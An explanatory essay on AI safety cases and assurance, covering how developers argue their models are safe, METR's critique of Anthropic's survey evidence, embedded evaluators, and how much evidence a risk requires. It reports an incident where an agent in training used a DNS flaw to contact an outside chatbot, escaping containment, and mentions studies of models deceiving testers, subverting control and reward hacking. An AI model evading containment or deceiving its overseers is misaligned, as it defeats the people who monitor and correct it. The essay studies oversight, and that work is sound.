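# Justified trust in AI: matching confidence to risk and stating what remains uncertain

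## What an assurance case is and how AI developers use it

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. When the property is that the system's risk is acceptable, engineers call it a safety case. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore platforms, railways and military aircraft have written safety cases for decades, usually because a regulator or senior manager had to decide whether a system could start operating. Since 2024, frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have started to borrow the method.

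An assurance case is meant to let people who did not build a system decide whether to rely on it. They need to know what the developer is claiming and why the tests are relevant to that claim, because the developer's word that the testing was thorough is not enough.

### Risk and safety

Engineers use "safe" in a weaker sense than everyday English, where a safe thing is one that cannot hurt you. The usual definitions come from *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for people who draft safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a spinning blade or a language model that can explain how to grow a pathogen. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to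 the hazard, whether something sets it off, and whether anyone can then avoid or limit the damage. The same hazard can therefore carry very different risks. A model that can explain how to grow a pathogen poses more risk when a hundred million strangers can use it than when only ten vetted scientists can.

The ISO/IEC guide defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of their society. Every product keeps some residual risk after measures to reduce it, so a safe product is not free of risk. The guide warns that the public tends to think it is.

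The definition also makes a seemingly technical word depend on a social judgment. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, specialists in critical software who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, give an example in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, a paper for a 2024 conference on AI safety frameworks. They report that people have judged death by autonomous vehicle to be 100 times less tolerable than death in an accident that a human driver starts. Crash tests cannot measure that difference. Because values and technology both change, a product can also stop counting as safe even if the product itself stays the same.

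### The parts of a case

The international standard on systems and software assurance, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved. Confidence here is the degree of belief that the claim is true.

A claim is a statement that could turn out false, such as "this model cannot help a novice build a weapon". Evidence is anything that bears on the claim, such as test results, an expert's analysis, operating records or a mathematical proof. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough to support the claim. The context specifies the system, users and conditions the claim covers. An assumption is a statement the case relies on without showing that it is true.

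Assurance cases often lack the argument. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, insist that a safety case is about outcomes. "We followed the design standard" and "we ran the best available tests" are claims about what the developer did. They also put the burden of proof on the developer, so the reader treats the system as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. A long list of passed tests does not meet that burden, because the reader still has to guess why those were the right tests.

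The same authors sketch a case for an imaginary model with a trillion parameters. Cut down to one top claim and two subclaims, it looks like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Context | Anyone with a free account can use the model online. An AI assistant watches activity and flags suspected misuse to staff. |
| Assumption | Later improvements stay within a set margin, which allows for a year of progress in prompting and supporting software and for some further training. Beyond the margin, the developer must write a new case. |
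| Top claim | The chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. |
| Subclaim 1 | A model can cause such an event only if it has at least one capability on a list of "red lines". |
| Evidence for subclaim 1 | A report on how the developer searched for risks, with outside verification; a consultation with named experts who set the red lines. |
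| Subclaim 2 | The model crosses none of the red lines, and will not cross one within the margin. |
| Evidence for subclaim 2 | Capability tests, with their methods and code; a report by outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its failures); a forecast of later improvements. |
| Argument | If mass harm requires crossing a red line, and the model crosses none, the model cannot cause mass harm even if it tries. |

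People in the field call this an inability argument. Buhl and colleagues offer it as an illustration, without claiming it would be good enough for a real system. That caution is sensible because the argument's weak points are easy to find once it is written down. Even if the capability tests were flawless, the case would fail if the experts had missed a route to mass harm. The top claim also includes a very small number. None of the listed evidence measures a rate near that small, so the case depends entirely on the reasoning about red lines.

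Subclaim 2 has a further gap. Suppose the red-teamers spent a month trying to get dangerous instructions out of the model and failed. The developer has measured only that these people failed in that month, but it wants to claim that the model lacks the capability. Bloomfield and Rushby separate the measured claim from the useful claim and ask for a theory that justifies inferring the second from the first. Ordinary software has some such theories, which explain why a clean result on a particular sort of test supports a particular conclusion about the code. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that AI evaluation mostly lacks them.

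They also want a finished case to state how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. For example, assessors might be 95% confident that an aircraft function's probability of critical failure is below one in a billion per hour. The 95% describes the assessors' own reliability, and means they should expect to be wrong one time in twenty. Without it, a reader can't tell how much to rely on the failure estimate.

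### Eight steps of critical-systems engineering

The assurance case comes at the end of a longer process. Bloomfield and Rushby break the traditional version of that process into eight steps, illustrated here with an aircraft autopilot.

1. Engineers describe the environment: the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and how they fail, the other systems and people involved.
2. They write the system requirements, which state the effects the autopilot must have (hold altitude within a certain range) and leave open how it will achieve them.
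3. They analyse hazards, looking for circumstances in which the system and its environment could together cause harm, such as the nose pitching down without a command.
4. They write safety requirements, which limit behaviour and failure rates. One such rule is that no single fault may bring about a catastrophe.
5. They validate those requirements by checking that they deal with all the hazards. Remedies can bring hazards of their own (a fire-suppression system can fail too), so the engineers repeat the work until it settles.
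6. They specify how the system will work. Any new danger they notice on the way sends them back to the hazards.
7. They build the system and verify it against the specification and the safety requirements, using reviews, tests, proofs, or monitors that check it while it runs.
8. They write the assurance case, which argues that all of this is sufficient for the top safety claim. The authority then decides whether the aircraft may enter service.

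According to Bloomfield and Rushby, failures to catch bugs during verification (step 7) have caused no accidents of modern aircraft, even though the methods are fairly elementary: code review, automated code analysis and testing, with very little formal proof. The failures trace to requirements validation (step 5), and often through it to the earlier steps. In their example, the two fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the flight-control function MCAS, the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor. They rate hazard analysis (step 3), requirements validation and the assurance case itself (step 8) as the most difficult and failure-prone of the eight steps.

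Machine learning makes steps 6 and 7 hard because engineers have no real specification to verify a neural network against. Training sets the network's parameters, and engineers do not understand in detail how those parameters work in a given instance. They therefore treat the model as a black box and rely on random tests, red-teaming and robustness checks, which in the two authors' view "deliver very low confidence".

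A general-purpose model makes steps 1 to 5 hard as well, because its developer does not know the environment in which it will be used. One customer uses the model to draft letters and another lets it run servers, and the hazards have little in common. Aviation avoids this problem by not certifying software alone. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a function in a particular aircraft. A company that builds a medical product on a general-purpose model could work through steps 1 to 5 for that product. It is much less clear what the model's own developer can usefully claim before anyone knows the product.

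Frontier developers have mostly responded by arguing about selected worst cases, such as biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this as plausible but object that nobody has explained how the worst cases were chosen, and that small harms become serious when a product repeats them on a vast scale. They would prefer developers to take some representative applications through all eight steps. They also recommend guards, which are simple, thoroughly assured components that check the main system while it runs. For example, a reactor's protection system needs only a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow, not a detailed model of the core. Guards work where checking a result is easier than producing it, but checking a model's open-ended text or code will often be difficult.

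### From nuclear power to frontier AI

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of AI safety cases. At the time, assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport mostly meant following design rules. Buhl and colleagues write that a series of accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, because a company could follow every rule without asking what might go wrong at its own plant. British regulations made safety cases compulsory for offshore installations in 1992 and for railways in 1994. Aerospace and defence also adopted them, and by 2014 about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way to draw the argument as a diagram. Makers of autonomous vehicles later began using safety cases too.

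Assurance cases have spread despite uncertainty about how well they work. Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases but acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. Critics have long said that a bad case gives false assurance and that good ones are very hard to write or review.

In 2024 two groups of researchers, one of them Buhl's, proposed safety cases for frontier models, the UK's AI Security Institute built a research agenda around them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind added them to their safety frameworks. Much of the justification was that other dangerous industries already used the method. Feakins and colleagues point out that this precedent helps only if AI developers adopt the techniques as well as the name. In the older industries, a safety case starts before design and continues until decommissioning, whereas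 AI safety cases have concentrated on release and on the fact that tests at that point found nothing alarming. They observe that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because the test flights succeeded. The criticism is a little unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who say that a case can begin before development and inform decisions about training, but it accurately describes the focus of most of the work so far.

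### Where practice stands at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out guidelines that apply before a model is released. It calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. Ideally, that documentation would amount to a safety case. For now, OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

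卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reported for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that each case must cover how training shapes the model's behaviour, how OpenAI contains the model, and how it monitors it. Another staff member then writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the case and independently estimating the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior research and safety leaders review the result, and any of them can veto the training run. If staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If a new problem, such as a security hole, could invalidate the case, the company must activate a plan to pause every affected run. 卜 wrote that OpenAI was still putting these measures in place.

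The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes an incident that illustrates the last rule. On September 20, eight days before the guidelines came out, an agent in training used a flaw in the training environment's DNS, the service that turns internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught it within 15 minutes, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. In any safety case, the subclaim "the model cannot reach the internet" would have been false that day. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers of blocking.

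In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's path from training to public release into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, as 日本時事新聞 reports, and if the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release. An internal advisory group can check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

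OpenAI relies on different safeguards at each stage. During research it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think it can yet rely on the model's own good behaviour to prevent harm. Once employees use the model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, and much of the isolation is gone. An argument that supported the research stage therefore gives very little support for the next one, and OpenAI needs a new argument each time. A review is an occasion to make that argument but does not ensure that it is a good one, and in September OpenAI itself described its arguments as "aspirational".

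### Safety cases, system cards and risk reports

AI developers publish several kinds of document that can be mistaken for safety cases. One is a safety framework, a company-wide policy that sets out which capabilities would trigger which precautions. A safety case concerns one system, and Buhl and colleagues add that it must both show that the developer followed its framework and explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable.

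A system card is a developer's published account of a model's tests, behaviour and safeguards. When OpenAI releases a frontier model, it publishes a system card that includes the results of its capability and safety evaluations. A risk report is closer to a safety case, because the developer argues for a conclusion about the overall level of severe risk from its models. But a risk report may cover several models at once, and the developer can write one without setting a tolerable level of risk in advance or supporting each claim with its own evidence. A risk report that did both for a particular system and use would be a safety case.

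A system card can supply much of the evidence for a safety case but not the argument, so two people can accept every result in the card and still disagree about whether the company should have released the model.

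## When trust in an AI system is justified

Someone who has read a safety case still has to decide whether to rely on the system. They can go wrong by trusting a dangerous system or by refusing a safe one. They can also make the right choice for bad reasons, which is harder to notice because no harm follows.

### Trust, trustworthiness, confidence and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system or on someone's word about it. A system is trustworthy for a given task if it deserves that reliance. A person can be confident in a claim about a system while having little trust in the system itself. For example, a bank's engineer who is 99% confident that a model misjudges one loan in five will not let it approve loans. People can also rely on a system without trust or confidence. A hospital patient relies on whatever software reads her scans, often without knowing that the software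 exists.

The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body that advised on data and AI, based its plan for an AI assurance industry on the difference between trust and trustworthiness. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) defines misplaced trust as trust in an untrustworthy technology or an untrustworthy organisation deploying it, which exposes people to harm. Unjustified mistrust is the opposite mistake, in which people don't trust something trustworthy and miss out on its benefits. Justified trust is trust in something trustworthy. CDEI has no name for the fourth case, in which people refuse to trust something untrustworthy, though that is also a good result.

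CDEI identifies two obstacles to justified trust. The information problem is finding out, reliably and consistently, whether a system is trustworthy. The communication problem is getting evidence of this to the people who need it in a form they can use. A developer can solve one without the other, by running excellent tests but describing them in terms only specialists can follow, or by clearly summarizing tests that establish almost nothing. CDEI models its remedy on accounting, where an auditor examines a company's accounts against set criteria on behalf of the people who will rely on them. The auditor's evidence has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable.

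In her 2013 lecture *What we don't understand about trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill objects to the common political aim of raising trust in general. She argues for more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy. To place trust intelligently, people have to ask what they are trusting somebody to do. O'Neill would trust a certain teacher to teach a class to read, but not to drive the school minibus. For each task she asks whether the person is competent, honest and reliable, and she expects anyone who wants to be trusted to supply simple evidence on those points. Opinion polls are little help because they measure how much people trust, but not whether that trust is justified. Many experiments on users' trust in AI systems have the same limitation.

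*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar idea to machines. In its account, a user trusts a model to keep a particular contract, such as reading a certain kind of scan accurately, and accepts the harm that could follow if it does not. The trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. One test is whether the user would trust a worse model less. Somebody who trusts a model because it writes fluently fails this test, since a less accurate model could write just as fluently. Warranted trust can come from following the model's reasoning and seeing that it is sound, or from evidence about its behaviour, such as test results or an expert's assessment. Almost everyone outside a frontier developer has to rely on evidence about behaviour.

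CDEI's formula treats trust as justified whenever the trusted thing is trustworthy, so trust based on a lucky guess would qualify. CDEI presumably did not intend this, since it also wants people to have the evidence they need to justify their trust. Whether justified trust requires evidence matters in practice when a system seems safe but the case for its safety is poor.

### A safe model with a weak case

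Anthropic published a case of this kind, its *Risk Report*, in February 2026. The report assesses several ways the company's models might contribute to a catastrophe. In one, AI automates research and development and speeds up a technical field so much that the global balance of power shifts or humanity loses control. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe by this route as "very low".

Anthropic argued that the risk was low because Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was not at or very close to the point of fully automating R&D in key fields. It used AI research as an early proxy for the other fields because it understood that field best. But its tests could no longer support much of the argument. Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set of research problems. On another set it scored 0.613, which was too high to rule out a match with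 an entry-level researcher, since Anthropic had decided that this required a score below 0.6.

That left a staff survey as the main evidence. Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether better supporting software was more than 50% likely to turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none of them thought so.

In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR accepted that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. Based on that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

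METR's most damaging objection concerns the answers employees could choose from. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%. METR suggested adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

Anthropic had also miscounted. Five of the 16 employees had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some after a follow-up,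 and one did not directly answer.

METR rated the miscount a significant issue in its original review. It then wrote a second version without that objection, because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. It published both versions but recommended the original to readers.

Anthropic also followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, so any pressure they felt would have pushed the result toward lower risk. METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong, although it saw only summaries of the exchanges. The survey's wording could have had a similar effect. Staff read at the start that the survey was a main input on "ruling out" a higher capability level, and the key question was under a heading about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

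METR also doubted that employees could judge such things well, even with neutral wording. In its 2025 trial, experienced software developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%.

METR treated the small sample of sixteen people as a minor issue, and CDEI's two standards for evidence, sufficiency and appropriateness, help explain why. A larger sample would have made the evidence more sufficient but no more appropriate. Even if a thousand employees had ticked "below 50%", Anthropic would not have shown that the risk was very low.

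Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. Anthropic gave no explicit reason to expect that AI would automate AI research before it automated, say, dangerous biology. It also argued only against full automation, but METR pointed out that progress could speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction of research.

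METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a risky field of science. Anthropic had also privately shared more material, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this material useful but not sufficient without the outside evidence.

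METR called a flaw "critical" only if it was severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the key conclusion. It already had independent reasons to accept that conclusion, so it called none of the flaws critical. METR said that without those reasons it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have called some flaws critical if the answers had not satisfied it. A reader who looked only at the grades would therefore think the case was stronger than METR did.

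A record of several months of public use cannot support the earlier decision to release a model. METR's agreement is therefore good reason to think Opus 4.6 was safe in this respect, but it does not show that Anthropic had good enough reason to think so when it released the model.

Suppose a reader in February trusted the model because of the survey. As far as anyone can tell, the model deserved that trust, so it would count as justified under CDEI's formula. It fails the test from Jacovi and colleagues, because employees who thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher would have ticked the same box, and the reader would have trusted the model just as much. A reader who relied on METR's evidence had better grounds for trust, because a far more capable model would probably have done better in METR's tests and left some trace in public use. If justified trust requires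 good enough evidence as well as a trustworthy system, only the second reader's trust was justified.

Odd Ivar Haugen, who works on assurance at the Norwegian certification company DNV, points out in *Building Confidence* (2025) that sound reasoning does not guarantee a true conclusion. People who trust an unsafe system after reading an excellent case for it have misplaced their trust, but they may have done nothing wrong, since they had only the evidence to judge it by.

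### Trust in machines and trust in people

Haugen would object to some of this language. He holds that a technical system can merit confidence by demonstrating its capability, but that trust depends on intentions, and a responsible agent has to earn it over time by keeping to sound ethical principles. Only people and institutions could then earn trust.

Philosophers have similarly distinguished trust from reliance. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), gave the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. On this view, a driver whose brakes fail has relied on the brakes, but only the manufacturer or the mechanic can have betrayed her trust.

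The disagreement is partly about what "trust" means. If it means a willingness to rely on something, people can trust brakes without supposing that brakes have intentions. The rest of the objection is sound but matters less than it seems to, because the reader of a safety case relies mostly on people. Almost none of the people who read Anthropic's February report had studied Opus 4.6 closely, so they depended on Anthropic to report its survey honestly and on METR to notice any inaccuracies. Haugen's demand for a record of responsible conduct applies fully to both organisations.

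Separating trust in a company from trust in its models is also useful because a company's record of honest reporting is some evidence that its next report will be honest, while a model's test results do not carry over to the next model unless someone argues that the two are similar enough.

Haugen's division is somewhat harder to apply to frontier models. A demonstration merits confidence only if the system will behave similarly when nobody is testing it. Engineers can usually assume this about brakes, but Anthropic could not assume it about Opus 4.6. The company had to address questions that assessors used to ask only about people, and its risk report argues at length that the model had no dangerous goals of its own and could not deceive its testers well enough to invalidate the evidence.

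### Relying on an argument one cannot check

Most people who make decisions about an AI system cannot check the whole argument for it. A chief executive may not follow the statistics, and even a specialist rarely has time to rework every part. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for such people to decide responsibly.

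Under this proposal, the decision-maker marks each part of the case as either direct grasp or warranted deference. Direct grasp means they can reconstruct, explain and defend that part themselves. Warranted deference means they cannot, but they know what the part contributes to the case and have defensible grounds for trusting the people who produced it, which they must write down.

The decision-maker also keeps a list of what they do not understand and notes whether the decision depends on each item. Not knowing how a test works internally may be harmless if only the result matters. If the decision depends on an assumption they only half understand, they have to learn enough to understand it, find grounds for deferring to someone else, or decline to decide.

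A civil servant assessing Opus 4.6 could do a fair amount of this herself. She needs no technical training to see that an answer of "below 50%" cannot support a rating of "very low". She probably could not judge METR's measurements of how well the model handles software tasks, so she would have to defer to METR on those and explain why it deserved her trust.

Barrett and colleagues tried their method for 12 weeks on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They started from Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5, which Barrett and others had already reviewed from outside. Four people played the domain experts and the decision-makers. When they wrote down what they understood, they had to admit to gaps, even though they had worked on the case. The team also designed tests of understanding, such as asking a decision-maker to predict how the case would change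 if one piece of evidence became weaker, but has not yet run them. The trial suggests that the exercise reveals what people don't understand, but nobody has shown that people who complete it defer to the right experts.

Deference can also pass through several people. In Barrett and colleagues' example, a chief executive defers to a chief technology officer, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. They leave open what would show that the whole chain is warranted. Each person might sincerely trust the next even if the safety engineers haven't checked the point that matters.

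Haugen describes a more general version of this problem. People can ask for a justification of any justification, so in practice they have to stop somewhere. Engineers often stop once they have shown that a system complies with an international standard. Haugen warns that stopping there may be too early for AI, because a standard for such a new technology may not reflect any established good practice.

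### The independence of assessors

Readers who rely on an outside assessor rather than the developer's own staff need grounds for trusting that assessor. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* lists impartiality, competence and professionalism. The organisation wants AI assessors to acquire much of what older professions have: an agreed framework of skills, published ethical standards, public registers of members, and bodies that investigate complaints and can remove people from the register. These arrangements would let people who cannot judge an assessor's work at least find out whether anyone has vetted the assessor.

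Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's criteria for evaluators. They need expertise, including an understanding of how tests of a model can go wrong. They should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks METR falls well short of real independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

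METR cannot force Anthropic to stop anything, which seriously limits it as a regulator, but it could still give readers good evidence. Social ties matter more to the quality of that evidence, because they could influence how METR interprets an ambiguous result. The May review is some evidence that METR is not generally reluctant to criticise Anthropic, since METR publicly rejected the company's evidence and corrected its count. But METR accepted the company's conclusion, so the review does not show what would happen if METR thought a model was dangerous.

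The terms of that review gave readers another reason for caution. Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto publication. It did neither, and it had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if the review never appeared. Even so, a developer with a veto can block reviews it dislikes, and readers cannot tell from a published review whether the developer would have blocked a harsher one. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

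OpenAI had similar control in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated its model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish its post. A developer may also face no outside review at all. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Anthropic trust with the power to request a review of the company's August 2026 report had not requested one.

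### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An assessor who sees only the documents a developer chooses to share cannot easily find out what is missing. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this access to a team of six from METR. They have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

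The new agreement also ended Anthropic's veto over METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, though Anthropic can still require some redactions. The company's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. O'Neill argued in her lecture that people can show they are trustworthy by making themselves vulnerable to those whose trust they want, as a shop does when it accepts returns. A developer that gives up its veto does something similar, because the evaluators can then contradict it in public.

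METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

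METR had the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers where they are relying on METR's judgment, as Barrett and colleagues ask, but does not let them check that judgment. This is a considerable limitation because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together. Readers who cannot see the data cannot use it to correct for an assessor's possible bias and must rely on the assessor's competence and independence, so Gyges's questions about social ties matter more when evidence is secret.

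Anthropic gives two substantive reasons for secrecy. Some of the relevant information, it says, could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Embedded evaluators are meant to let the company keep such information from the public while still sharing it with the evaluators. But readers can't always tell whether the company is withholding something to protect itself from competitors or to avoid embarrassment, so they have to trust METR to judge which it is.

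OpenAI took a more limited approach. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. The agreements also provide for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, will spend four months inside OpenAI. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training encourages models to subvert efforts to align or control them, whether models do this when OpenAI's own staff use them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes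 a narrower, six-week project in which its staff will review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and the choice of assessors but argues that access within an agreed scope does not meet that pledge. This seems a fair reading of the pledge. A narrow study can still be good evidence about a narrow claim about a model, but the danger is that people will treat it as evidence about the whole company.

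Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims, which would make it clearer what a favourable result covers. It also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. In its pilot, Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Readers need that explanation because a report of no problems means very little if the evaluators could not look where problems would have been.

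## How much evidence a given risk requires

A month of tests without failures may be enough evidence to trust a model that recommends films, but far too little to trust one that runs part of a power grid. Engineers and regulators usually say that evidence should be "proportionate", but they use the word to mean three different requirements.

Evidence should match the stakes, so a claim needs more support when people would die if it were false. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), written by members of a British network of safety engineers, applies this principle when it calls for cases "proportionate to the confidence required". Effort should also match the risk, so a company should spend more on preventing explosions than on preventing bruises. Reliance should match the evidence. For example, a bank with little evidence about a model should let it sort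 loan applications but not approve them.

A company can meet one of these demands and fail another. It might spend heavily on safeguards but have almost no evidence that they work, or it might run excellent tests, learn that a safeguard is weak, and rely on it anyway.

### The argument from inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic argument for matching evidence to stakes in 1953, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Inductive risk is the risk of error when someone accepts or rejects a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. The argument runs as follows:

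1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, including ethically.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgments as part of their work.

Rudner compared a claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with a claim that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. The drug claim needs far more certainty. The stakes change how probable a claim has to be before someone acts on it, but they don't make the claim more probable, so the argument doesn't justify wishful thinking.

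Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, rejected the first premise in 1956. He argued that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let the people making decisions choose whether to accept it. One hypothesis can bear on many decisions, and a mistake does more harm in some than in others, so no single standard of acceptance works for all of them. A developer that measures how often its model invents facts cannot know whether a reader wants help with a pub quiz or a prescription. If it publishes how confident it is in the error rate, both readers can use that figure to make their own decisions.

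Rudner had anticipated this objection, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the evidence supports that probability. Jeffrey was probably right to reject this argument, since a person can be 90% confident of something without first accepting a separate claim about their own confidence.

Heather Douglas gave a later reply, in 2000, that is harder to answer. She argued that value judgments affect research before anyone has a probability to report. Her example was studies in which pathologists looked for tumours in the livers of rats exposed to dioxin. Some slides were borderline. Counting them as tumours risks a false alarm and leaving them out risks missing a danger, so a pathologist has some reason to consider which mistake would be worse. AI evaluators face the same choice when a model gives a half-useful answer to a dangerous question.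 Anthropic also faced it when deciding how to treat an employee's missing survey answer, which it counted as a no.

Jeffrey's division of labour still suits outside evaluators fairly well, especially if they publish the result under both ways of counting the borderline cases. It doesn't suit a developer deciding whether to release a model, because releasing it means acting as though the safety claim were true, and to do that the developer has to decide that the evidence is good enough.

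### A threshold for relying on a system

A little arithmetic shows how quickly the required confidence rises. Suppose someone must either rely on a system or do without it. Relying on a sound system gains B, relying on an unsound one loses L, and doing without it gains and loses nothing. If p is the person's confidence that the system is sound, the expected gain from relying on it is:

pB − (1 − p)L

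This is positive when pB is greater than (1 − p)L. Adding pL to both sides gives p(L + B) > L, so the person should rely on the system only when:

p > L / (L + B)

| Loss if the system is unsound | Confidence required | Doubt the person can afford |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to B | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 19B | 95% | 1 in 20 |
| 99B | 99% | 1 in 100 |
| 9,999B | 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 |

The difference between 99% and 99.99% looks small, but the second leaves a hundredth of the doubt.

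By this standard, some evidence that looks strong supports very little. The 95% confidence in the earlier aircraft example would justify reliance only if a mistake did less than 19 times as much harm as a correct decision did good. The lowest answer in Anthropic's staff survey, "<50% chance", supports even less. Someone who knew only that the chance of a dangerous capability was below 50% could safely act as if the capability were absent only if a mistake did no more harm than a correct decision did good.

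Among other simplifications, the formula treats systems as either sound or unsound, although an unsound system may run for years without hurting anyone. L therefore has to be an average. If a flawed system has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster with a loss of D, then L is D/1,000. People often know even less about that chance than about the flaw.

It also adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. A developer gets much of the gain from a release, while other people bear much of the loss. Suppose a disaster would cost society 9,999B, but the company could lose at most 99B before going bankrupt. If the company considered only its own interests, it would require only 99% confidence when everyone else needed 99.99%.

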